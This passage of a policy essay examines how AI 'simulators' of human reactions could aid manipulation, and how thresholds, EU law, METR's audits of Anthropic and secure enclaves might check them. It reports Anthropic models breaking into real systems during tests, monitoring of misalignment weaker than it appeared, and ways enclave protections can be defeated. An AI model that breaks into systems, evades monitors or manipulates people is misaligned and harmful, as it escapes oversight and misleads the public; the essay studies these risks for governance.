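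Google DeepMind's threshold refers to interactions with the model, so it does not clearly cover a simulator that works behind the scenes. Akbulut and colleagues state that they tested only the risk that the model itself manipulates people, not its use as a tool for other influence campaigns. A specialised simulator may fall outside the framework altogether, because Google DeepMind defines a frontier model as one with "significant generality" whose abilities are near or above those of Google's other models.

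The framework gives the company some room to improve its tests. Google DeepMind says it tries to test models with the extra software and computing power that real systems are likely to have, which could include a simulator. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) also lists audio, video, images and agentic abilities among the things the company will study next. An agent that can run other programs could use a simulator before each reply.

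A suitable test would measure how much the simulator improves someone's choice of message. The easiest way to start is with messages whose effects on real people are already known from experiments the model cannot have seen. The simulator ranks messages on the same topic, and the tester calculates the correlation *r* between its predictions and the true effects. If *r* is 0.5 and the true effects have a spread of 1 pp, the formula applied to the vaccine posts gives a gain of about 0.93 pp from picking the message the simulator ranks highest out of 20.

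Confirming such a small gain directly would take about 16,000 people in each group, on the same assumptions as for testing a vaccine post. Conversations are easier to test because the simulator chooses again at every turn. Confirming a gain of 2.32 points, the amount the reward model added to the Llama chatbots in the British experiments, would take about 2,600 people per group. Both groups would talk to the same chatbot, but the simulator would choose among its draft replies for one group, and the choice would be random for the other.

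The trial should also measure whether the extra persuasion was manipulative. Participants could answer factual questions after the conversation, read a balanced summary, and say a week later whether they stood by their decision. If the simulator mainly increased decisions that people later regretted, or left them with more false beliefs, that would be good evidence of manipulation. A tester could repeat the trial with the best openly available simulator to see how much a new release would add to what people can already use.

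Such a test would still be hard to run on the topics that matter most. Researchers cannot ethically try to talk a patient out of chemotherapy, so for now developers have to extrapolate from mild cases they can test ethically, such as persuading someone to prefer a fictional supplement. King writes that Google DeepMind is exploring how to test manipulation ethically in more serious situations, such as discussions of deeply held personal beliefs.

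### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how developers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed while Meta refused. The safety and security chapter names four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation.

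The Code's description of manipulation is broader than Google DeepMind's. It covers models that enable someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. A simulator could do that by supplying forecasts to a campaign, without addressing a voter. However, signatories set their own risk levels and decide what evidence shows that a model is below them.

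The safety chapter applies only to general-purpose models with systemic risk. The AI Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can add smaller models. OSim-8B, the simulator from Carnegie Mellon University, is far below that line. Its base model, Qwen3-8B, learned from about 36 trillion tokens, so its training took roughly

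6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations,

about a sixth of the systemic-risk level. Turning it into a simulator of people added some 4.8 × 10²⁰ operations in the main stage, or 0.03%. Under the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, someone who modifies another developer's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original computing power. The Carnegie Mellon team would have needed over a thousand times as much.

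Computing power is a poor guide to how dangerous a simulator is. OSim-8B came within 3 points of the best large model at predicting answers in social science experiments. If the same team had built its simulator from a flagship model such as Gemini, the simulator would be easier to bring under the Code, even if its forecasts were barely better.

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI once had a persuasion threshold and removed it. Its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and models' ability to act autonomously. Under that framework, OpenAI could not release a model that still rated high after safeguards. In 2024 it rated GPT-4o as a medium risk for persuasion.

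OpenAI's revised framework of April 2025 dropped persuasion as a category. The company now tracks an ability only if it could cause severe harm that is sudden or impossible to remedy. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI said that persuasion did not meet its criteria and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, such as standards for showing where online content came from.

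OpenAI chose to deal with persuasion mainly through rules on how people use its products. Its October 2025 usage policies forbid political campaigning, lobbying and election interference. The December 2025 edition of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, allows them to write political arguments for a general audience but not to manipulate the political views of a particular person or demographic group. The company also investigates influence operations that use its products.

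This decision has some merit, because the experiments on persuasion have found changes of a few percentage points, which are hard to connect to thousands of deaths. Google DeepMind also expects the harm to develop slowly, but it kept its threshold and concluded that only moderate security was needed. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) likewise assesses harmful manipulation, along with weapons and cybersecurity.

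Usage rules only apply to customers after release, whereas a threshold requires the developer to find out before release what its model can do. OpenAI's rules on politics also would not cover the bank that searches for the letter predicted to bring in the most applications. As a signatory of the Code, however, OpenAI still has to assess manipulation by its largest models.

### Who can change the threshold

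Google DeepMind set its own threshold and can change it. The company calls the threshold "exploratory", says it may change substantially as research develops, and reviews the whole framework at least once a year. It has revised the framework three times since publishing it in May 2024. Some flexibility is sensible because a threshold written before anyone knew how to measure manipulation will probably need correcting. But Google DeepMind has a conflict of interest, since it would bear the burden of a strict threshold and also decides whether the threshold is too strict.

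Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert level for chemical and biological weapons risks. The company then revised its framework and found that the newer Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert level. It said the revised method was better calibrated to real-world harm, and it kept its safeguards in place as a precaution. Its explanation may well be right, but an outsider would have trouble telling whether the new method is more accurate or just more convenient for the company.

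Competition can also weaken a threshold even if its wording stays the same. When Google DeepMind decides whether a risk is acceptable, it can consider whether other companies already offer similar models with weaker safeguards. OpenAI's framework also lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This makes sense for a single release, because withholding a model does little good if people can get the same thing elsewhere. But if every company reasons this way, they all end up with the standards of the least careful one.

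Company procedures provide only a limited check. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk writes that the April update was an improvement overall, but that its new governance section was thin and the framework still relied on internal judgement with little accountability to outsiders. Google DeepMind says it aims to tell the authorities if a model reaches a threshold and poses a material, unmitigated risk to public safety, but the company itself decides whether the model has reached the threshold.

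The law makes it harder for a developer to change its safety framework unnoticed. Signatories of the EU Code have to give the AI Office their frameworks and any updates, and explain what changed and why. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks for catastrophic risk and to justify material changes within 30 days. But its definition of catastrophic risk covers weapons, serious crimes and cyberattacks by AI acting without meaningful human oversight, and loss of control. It does not mention mass manipulation, so a developer could probably drop its manipulation threshold without breaking that law. A signatory of the EU Code that dropped its threshold would still have to assess the risk, but it would choose the tests and the acceptable level of risk itself, though an outside auditor or the AI Office could challenge its choices.

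## Outside audits: METR's review of Anthropic and the EU's inspection powers

A developer that sets its own threshold also holds most of the evidence about whether its model has reached that threshold. An outside auditor needs to see some of this evidence to challenge the developer's account. Developers invite some audits, and the law requires others. For advanced AI models, invited auditors seem to have seen more evidence so far than auditors with legal powers, but a developer can refuse them access.

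### What an auditor of a simulator needs

Suppose a bank owns a simulator of its customers and says it uses the simulator only to check whether its letters mislead them. To test that claim, an auditor needs access to the simulator, its training data, a log of every query and records of what the bank did with the answers.

| Access to | What the auditor can find | What the auditor still misses |
|---|---|---|
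| The weights, or queries without filters or limits | How well the simulator predicts people, and which requests it refuses | What anyone has used it for |
| The training data | Personal data that the bank collected for another purpose; training that rewarded persuasion | Personal data that users paste in later |
| A log of every query | A licensed user or employee who tests hundreds of versions of one message | Queries to a copy outside the logged system |
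| Records of how staff used the answers | Whether the bank sent the clearest letter or the most profitable one | Decisions that nobody wrote down |

An auditor usually needs only unrestricted queries to measure how well the model ranks messages with known effects. With the weights as well, the auditor can retrain the model to see how easily someone who stole them could remove its refusals.

Misuse can be hard to find in the log. Suppose the bank's staff send the simulator 10 million queries a year, and 1,000 of them are part of a search for the letter that will bring in the most applications. A random sample of 1,000 queries has about a 10% chance (1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰) of including even one of them, and that one would look like ordinary testing. The auditor would do better to sort the log by user and look for people who submitted hundreds of versions of the same letter.

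Even that would prove only that somebody had searched, not why. To learn why, the auditor has to compare the letter the bank sent with the ones it rejected. Suppose the simulator predicted that 14% of customers would apply after reading the chosen letter and 11% after reading a rejected one. The bank may never have asked how many customers would misunderstand each letter, but an auditor with access to the simulator can still test this. If it predicts that 40% would misunderstand the chosen letter and 5% the rejected one, the bank's claim looks false.

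None of this would uncover a copy that someone runs off the record. An employee could keep one on a private computer, or the bank's managers could run one on a machine they don't mention to the auditor. The bank's computing bills would not give it away either. Take a simulator with 8 billion parameters, like OSim-8B, and a search through 1,000 letters with 1,000 simulated readers each, at 500 tokens per reading. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so the search needs

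2 × (8 × 10⁹) × (500 × 10⁶) ≈ 8 × 10¹⁸ operations.

A single H100 chip at 40% of its peak speed would finish in under six hours. An outsider who downloads an open model is not audited.

### METR reads Anthropic's risk report

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models. The reviews are among the best evidence of what an outsider can learn when a developer agrees to an audit, though they do not concern manipulation.

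Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a section on misalignment, when a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities and that severe misalignment is unlikely. It adds that if a model were misaligned, monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report, which includes material that Anthropic left out of the public version, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments, but did not change its conclusions.

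METR's reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and to the training meant to align the models. They thought Anthropic's report fell far short of what it would take to rule out misalignment with confidence, and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

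After reading examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, Jurkovic and colleagues concluded that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold them, since examples of weak monitoring could help someone evade it. But without METR's review, people who read only the public version would have had no way of knowing that the monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

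A simulator's developer could create the same false impression without lying, by reporting that it scans every query for suspicious searches but omitting twenty that the scan missed. METR's reason for agreeing also matters, because if an auditor clears a simulator for making poor predictions, the verdict holds only until the developer improves them.

### Errors an outsider can catch

A risk report contains what the developer chose to put in it, so an auditor can learn only a limited amount from reading it, however carefully. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of a different section from an earlier report, in which Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a survey of how people at Anthropic used the model. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also thought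 the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about the risk.

METR still agreed with the conclusion because it had other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed if it had had only Anthropic's report. An auditor of a simulator would find such independent evidence harder to get. Outsiders would probably hear about a model that could automate a whole field of research, but a customer who receives a misleading letter from a bank would not know that the bank had tried a thousand others on the simulator.

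Preparing for an audit can also lead a company to find problems it had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts in July for cases in which its models had broken into real systems during tests, and found three. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, it found a set that the search had missed, containing a fourth break-in, which had happened in January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, and a first scan flagged 9.2 million for its Claude model to review. The wider search found no other cases as serious.

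The episode shows the value of audits, since the fourth case might have stayed hidden for longer without METR's request. But Anthropic overlooked some of these transcripts even though it had every reason to find them, so an auditor who asks for "all the logs" gets only the logs that the developer knows about.

### Access that a developer can withdraw

METR's access has varied with each review. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts. In a March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw five passages missing from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions.

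Anthropic went much further in October, when *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. The team has six people, with company equipment and office space, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on the same risks. It has given up its veto over what METR publishes and can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customers' data. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

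In November, METR published the results of deeper access in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A developer's own governance body has little incentive to make this kind of challenge. An auditor with similar access to Google DeepMind could dispute a finding that a model was still below the manipulation threshold.

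METR had deeper access for a companion study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research than it had for the lightweight review, but the published report was more heavily redacted. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose the redactions and to describe, in general terms, which important evidence was missing. The public therefore got a better-informed verdict but has to take more of it on trust.

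Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, disputes that METR deserves that trust, arguing that it is too close to Anthropic, too small and too weak. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. It takes no cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models for research. It has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom bank regulators place inside large banks, but Gyges points out that a bank, unlike Anthropic, cannot send its examiners away.

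Gyges wrote in September, before Anthropic published the terms, and Anthropic's decision to give up the veto answers part of the criticism. METR has also twice found Anthropic's evidence inadequate, which counts against the idea that friendship has made it lenient. The criticism that METR lacks authority is harder to answer, because METR could do little but complain in public if Anthropic ended the arrangement.

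That may be enough for a company that wants a reputation for safety. It would do nothing about a company that uses a simulator to sell bad loans, because such a company would not invite METR in. Anthropic and other developers have pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but their pledge does not bind a lender or a political consultancy.

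### Yearly audits of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires independent audits, at least once a year, of online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as very large. The company must pay for the audit, give the auditor access to relevant data and premises, and answer questions. If the auditor finds shortcomings, the company has a month to set out how it will fix them or explain why it won't. It then publishes the audit report, without confidential information.

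The law sets independence rules for auditors that METR's arrangement lacks. An audit firm must not have sold the platform other services on the same matters in the previous year, and it cannot audit the platform for more than ten years in a row or charge a fee that depends on the result. But the platform chooses and pays the firm, while METR takes no money from the companies it reviews.

These audits could cover a simulator that Meta used to design Facebook's feed. A very large platform has to assess the risks its service poses to elections, public health and people's well-being, including risks from the algorithm that ranks posts. An auditor can ask how the company tests changes to the algorithm, but the auditor's task is to judge whether the platform has met its legal duties. If the assessment leaves out the simulator, the auditor has to think to ask about it.

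Since October 2025, the Digital Services Act has also let researchers apply through a national regulator for a platform's unpublished data to study these risks. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, show that they can keep the data secure, and publish their results free of charge. A platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would endanger its security or trade secrets. Qualified researchers do not need to go through the regulator for data that anyone can see on the platform.

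### The decision against X

On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million in its first decision that a company had broken the Digital Services Act. One breach concerned X's blue check marks, which anyone could buy without X properly verifying who they were. The other two involved information that outsiders need to study what happens on the platform:

- X has to keep a searchable archive of its advertisements. The Commission found that the archive left out an advertisement's content and topic and the organisation that paid for it, and that it was slow to use.
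- X's terms of service barred eligible researchers from collecting public data independently, for example with software that copies it from the site. The Commission also found that X's own process for granting access put unnecessary obstacles in their way.

A working archive would help outsiders judge a campaign that had used a simulator, though it would not prove that the campaign had used one. Researchers would see only the winning advertisement, not the 999 that lost, and a talented copywriter might have written the same thing. They could still test whether the advertisement misleads people by showing it to volunteers and measuring how many came away with a false belief, and for that purpose the advertisement is better evidence than the simulator's log.

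The case also shows that compulsion can take far longer than an election campaign. The Commission opened its investigation in December 2023 and took two years to reach a decision, which X then challenged in court.

### The AI Office's powers

Unlike the Digital Services Act, which regulates platforms' services, the AI Act gives the European Commission powers over AI models themselves. The Commission has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the Commission's AI Office can demand documents, carry out evaluations and request access to models.

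Under the Act, the AI Office normally begins by asking a provider for documents and information, as it has with OpenAI and Anthropic since their agents broke into other companies. If the answers are not enough to judge compliance, the office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can also evaluate one of the most capable models to investigate a risk to society, in particular after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The provider may have to give access through an interface or other technical means, including the source code. The Commission can then order the provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

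The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) notes that the Commission can fine a provider simply for refusing a request for information. The Act also allows fines for incomplete or misleading answers, so a developer could be fined for leaving a machine off its list.

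The Commission includes harmful manipulation among the systemic risks that the rules cover, according to the Associated Press report *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026). The AI Office could therefore require Google to provide the full results of its manipulation tests, or to say whether anyone had tested a model together with a simulator that chose the model's replies.

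The EU's inspection powers apply only to providers of general-purpose models. National authorities would therefore usually have to rely on the bans on manipulation to deal with a small specialised simulator or a bank that uses someone else's model.

Staffing is another limit. Stan counted 36 people in the unit responsible for evaluating models. Three days later, McNeil reported that the AI Office was taking on 38 more people to monitor companies around the world. At one transcript a minute each, 36 people would need about two and a half years of full-time work to read the 9.2 million that Anthropic's scan flagged. Anthropic had its own model read them instead. A regulator would also have to use AI for such a search, and it should avoid using the model of the company under investigation.

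### Whistleblowers

An employee may know about a copy of a simulator when the copy doesn't appear in any log. The Cambridge Analytica affair became a worldwide scandal in March 2018 after Christopher Wylie, who had worked for the company, described its methods to journalists. Until then, Facebook had relied largely on signed assurances that the data had been deleted.

People who work for AI companies can report suspected breaches confidentially through the AI Office's whistleblower tool. McNeil mentions a separate tool for people who use AI systems, and adds that the Commission reserves the right to interview a company's staff during an investigation. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act against dismissal and other retaliation, if they had reasonable grounds to believe the information was true. The directive also covers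 contractors and former employees.

An employee's report is most useful to an authority that can act on it. Suppose a data engineer tells the AI Office that the marketing team of a large AI developer runs a simulator on a computer under somebody's desk. The office can then ask the developer to list every system that predicts customers' responses. The managers, who don't know who has talked, have to disclose the computer or risk a fine for a misleading answer. The possibility of a report makes hiding the computer riskier even if nobody makes one.

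However, a simulator needs few people, so it is easier to keep secret than a large training project. If each person who knows about it has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the probability that at least one of *n* people does is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 79% for 30 people and 14% for three. Whistleblowers can't expose an employee who has copied the model home and told nobody.

Employees may also be unsure whether they have anything to report. An engineer may see colleagues choose the letter predicted to draw the most applications, but most marketing departments would call that normal, and lawyers disagree about when it becomes illegal. The directive may also do little to protect an engineer in California who works for an American company. California's Senate Bill 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks, but its definition of those risks does not mention manipulation.

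### Does an audit create new holders of the model?

Every auditor with deep access is one more person who could leak a dangerous model or misuse it. This worry is reasonable for simulators because they can be small, and a single theft is enough. At two bytes per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

An auditor can examine a model without taking a copy away. METR's team works on equipment that Anthropic supplies, and the AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate a model through an interface. An auditor could also run tests inside a secure enclave without being able to copy the weights. If hundreds of a developer's own employees already have access to a model, six more people under the same security rules add little to the danger, and they add none when anyone can download the model, as with OSim-8B.

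A simulator's logs may need more protection than its weights. They can contain customers' personal details and a campaign's unpublished drafts, already ranked by predicted effect. If an auditor leaked the top-ranked drafts, a manipulator could use them without running the simulator. The developer can replace names with codes before the auditor arrives. An auditor checking only whether someone searched for misleading messages can start with the number and timing of queries, then ask for the text of the suspicious ones.

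Unlike most auditors from nonprofits or accounting firms, governments can also reach millions of people, and some would like to know which message would calm the public or win an election. An authority that inspects a simulator of its own country's voters should therefore be allowed to query it under supervision, but not be given its weights. The developer should log those queries too, and a court or a data protection regulator should be able to read them.

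## Secure enclaves: hardware that limits what a model's holder can do

Auditors, the developer's employees and the company that rents computers to the developer are all less dangerous if they can only query a simulator than if they can also copy it. A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, can enforce this limit in hardware because a program inside it can work on data that the machine's operator cannot read.

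Purely mathematical methods could do some of what enclaves do, but they are slow. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that a cryptographic proof that a particular model produced an output slows the model down by several orders of magnitude. An enclave on a modern AI chip slows it by less than 5%, according to *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026).

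### How an enclave could hold a simulator

Suppose a developer has a simulator that predicts whether a letter will mislead its readers. It wants banks to use the simulator without any bank, cloud company or employee getting the weights. A design in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by a security company and an AI developer, could be adapted as follows:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and puts the decryption key on a separate computer, the key server. The encrypted file is useless without the key, so it can sit on an ordinary disk.
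2. The developer writes a small program that loads the simulator, runs it on a letter and outputs either "misleading" or "not misleading". It publishes the source code.
3. A computer with a suitable chip starts the program in an enclave. The chip computes a hash of the software, a short number that changes if anyone alters even one character. Engineers call this measurement.
4. The chip signs the hash with a private key that never leaves it. The chip's maker publishes a certificate for each chip, so anyone can check that the signature came from a genuine one. The signed statement is a remote attestation.
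5. The key server compares the hash with its list of approved programs. If the hash is on the list, the server sends the decryption key in a form that only this enclave can read.
6. The enclave decrypts the weights inside its protected memory. The bank checks the attestation for itself, sends an encrypted letter and gets back one of the two verdicts.

Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write the attestation as

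σ = Sign(Hash(code), nonce),

where the nonce is a random number that the key server or the bank picks afresh for each request. It shows that the attestation is new and not a recording from a time when the machine was running different software.

The chip measures the compiled program rather than the source code that people read. The developer therefore needs a reproducible build, which means that anyone who compiles the same source gets an identical file with the same hash. Trask and colleagues point out that one honest person who rebuilds the program and gets a different hash is enough to expose a substitution.

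Attestation shows which program is running, but not whether it is safe. If the approved software allowed remote logins, an administrator could change it after the chip had signed the hash. The program therefore must exclude remote logins and debugging tools, and have very few ways to send data out. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, lists restricted input and output channels among the main elements of the technique.

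The output needs particular care, because Duddu and He found that a model inside an enclave can still reveal secret inputs in its answers. They trained their models to resist this and added a monitor that rewrites suspicious answers. A program that returns only one of two verdicts can leak much less. A simulator with 8 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, contains 128 billion bits, and each verdict reveals at most one, so copying the weights this way is impractical.

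Someone could still train an imitation on the yes-or-no verdicts. But at 20 queries a day, it would take eight years to collect as many examples as OdysSim's developers used for distillation, and a model learns far less from a verdict than from the full written replies those developers had.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple has run a system of this kind, Private Cloud Compute, since 2024. It handles requests that are too demanding for the model on a person's iPhone. It is designed to protect users' data rather than a model's weights, but it is a useful precedent because it is also meant to keep out Apple's own staff.

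Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* promises that the servers use a person's data only to answer the request and then delete it. Nobody at Apple can see the data, even while fixing an outage, and an attacker cannot target one person's requests without attacking the whole system. To enforce these promises technically, Apple left out remote logins and general-purpose logging. Only measurements Apple specified in advance can leave a server.

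Apple also records the hash of every software release in a public log that it can add to but cannot secretly edit. Before an iPhone sends a request, it checks that the server's attestation matches a release in the log. To run a version that kept users' messages, Apple would have to add its hash to the log, or iPhones would not send it anything.

| Promise | What outsiders can check | What they take on trust |
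|---|---|---|
| The server runs a published release | The phone compares the attestation with the log | Apple's chips and the keys that certify them |
| The software does not keep data | Researchers can inspect the compiled programs and run a version on a Mac | Most of the source code, which Apple does not publish |
| Nobody has tampered with the server | An observer from outside Apple monitors the checks on new servers | Apple's account of the process |

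Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a security firm's assessment, called Apple's design far better than many others. It added that Apple could keep its promise to retain nothing only if it used the servers to run models and not to train them, since a trained model retains some information from its training data. A simulator that keeps learning from the letters banks submit would likewise retain some of their information.

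In June 2026 Apple extended the system to Google's data centres, which use NVIDIA and Intel chips. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, any component that could leak users' data if compromised needs attestation from at least two independent suppliers, so one supplier's failure is not enough to expose the data. Apple also keeps a tamper-evident ledger of every Google machine in the system. Google Cloud says the two companies built open-source software for the host machines so that outsiders can inspect it. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

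Apple is still the only party that approves the software. The public log would expose a harmful update, but nobody else could block it. Private Cloud Compute also does not stop Apple from running the same model on a different computer for its own purposes, which Apple never promised to rule out.

This much privacy could be a drawback for a simulator, because it would protect a propagandist ranking a hundred anti-vaccine posts as much as a patient asking about a rash. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* points out that the provider of such a service cannot read users' queries, and that a subpoena cannot make it hand them over.

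### Audits inside enclaves

An enclave can also let an auditor test a simulator without seeing its weights or revealing the test messages to the developer. The auditor supplies messages whose effects on real readers are known but unpublished, and the developer supplies the weights. The enclave outputs the correlation between predicted and true effects. Because the developer never sees the messages, it cannot train the next version on them.

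Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute ran a trial AI evaluation in a secure enclave in 2024 with the nonprofit OpenMined, whose software coordinated the test. They used the old open model GPT-2 and five rows from a biology dataset as stand-ins. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the whole process took 28 minutes, including 71 seconds of computing. People spent most of the remaining time preparing the test and agreeing on what to run.

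The first such test with a company's real model came in 2026, when Google DeepMind let AVERI, an AI auditing nonprofit, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite inside an enclave. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced the test in August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. AVERI used prompts about weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm that no model had processed before. Google could not see the prompts, and the evaluators could not see the model's weights.

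Code ran only after both sides had approved it. This is difficult when the code is secret, so Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code. The enclave would check that the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out. Gemini did not fully meet this standard because removing its proprietary functions would have taken Google too much engineering work, and AVERI knowingly accepted this.

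Google also owned the model, ran the cloud, and signed and verified the attestation. This is tolerable when the aim is to prevent a company from training on test questions by accident or out of temptation, but it would not be if the developer were suspected of hiding misuse.

A developer could also pass an audit with one model and then serve customers another. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a University of Cambridge prototype that addresses this by publishing the audit result in a public log, together with hashes of the model and the test. Customers then use the model through an enclave that checks the model's hash against the log, so they can verify that the model answering them is the one that passed.

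The prototype was expensive because it ran on ordinary processors in Amazon's enclaves. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 for the same model on a graphics chip without an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expected a version on suitable graphics chips to cost as little as five times the price without an enclave. Trask and colleagues cite a smaller slowdown, which suggests the cost may be lower still.

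NIST, the US government's standards agency, is working with OpenMined on evaluations that keep models and data private. These evaluations can measure how well a simulator predicts people, but an auditor still needs query logs and staff records to find out what anyone used it for.

### Who could still get around the enclave

A developer has the weights before it seals them in an enclave, so it can keep a copy outside. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that insecure backups can defeat the enclave's protections, but they are concerned with theft. Even a perfectly secure backup defeats those protections if the concern is misuse by the developer itself, for example by its marketing department.

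The developer also writes the program inside the enclave. It could approve an update that returns exact percentages instead of verdicts, and the chip would attest to the new program just as it did to the old one. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* says that its system does not protect against malicious software from the model's provider or a compromised administrator of the key server. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* says that the decision about what counts as trusted "ultimately rests on the keyserver", so a developer that runs its own key server can approve any program.

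Everyone has to trust the chip maker. If the secrets inside its chips leaked, or it mishandled the keys it uses to certify them, someone could forge an attestation for a program that copies the weights. Outsiders also can't inspect the lowest layers of software on the chip. Cohere's *Security Model* lists Cohere itself among the parties its customers need not trust, which is unusual for an AI company, but those customers still have to trust the closed components from the hardware and cloud suppliers.

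Attackers with physical access to a machine have defeated current enclaves from Intel and AMD. SecurityWeek reported that one team also broke the attestation of NVIDIA's AI chips. In September 2026, The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reported another attack on Intel and AMD enclaves. Intel and AMD responded to the earlier findings by saying that attacks requiring physical access fall outside their products' threat model, the list of dangers the products are meant to withstand.

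That reply is reasonable for a bank that rents computers from a large cloud company with guards and locked cages. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) likewise says that enclaves protect against attacks by software, so users have to judge the security of the machine's location separately. But the reply is much less convincing when the enclave is meant to restrain the owner of the building. SecurityWeek reported that researchers behind one of the attacks suggested rogue cloud employees, data centre technicians or law enforcement might carry it out. A developer with its own data centre has the same physical access and more time to use it.

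Attestation shows what software a machine is running but not whose machine it is, a weakness that SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes. So a regulator that wanted an enclave to restrain a developer would have to require someone else to house the computer. Tamper-resistant chips may eventually help. AMD announced tamper-resistant versions of its Versal chips in November 2026, according to TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*, but these are not the server processors that cloud enclaves use.

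### What would narrow the gaps

| Gap | What would narrow it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The developer keeps a copy | Train inside the enclave, or destroy all other copies | On sale for fine-tuning; a research problem for the largest models |
| The developer approves a harmful update | A public log of approved programs | In use at Apple |
| One party controls the decryption key | Split the key among several parties | Established mathematics; a proposal for AI models |
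| A chip maker's keys leak | Require attestation from two suppliers | In use for some of Apple's components |
| The host opens the machine | House it elsewhere, with tamper switches and outside observers | Partly in use at Apple |

If training takes place inside the enclave, the finished weights never exist outside it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe this as an option for dangerous models, because even the owner would have no direct access. Google Cloud sells enclaves for fine-tuning. Training the largest models this way is much harder because it requires thousands of chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reported in April that enclaves on AI chips did not yet extend across multiple chips.

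Training a simulator takes less computing power. By the earlier estimate, a single H100 chip could do OSim-8B's main stage of training in about two weeks, if the developers could fit the training into the chip's memory. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) also describes enclaves as already workable for smaller models.

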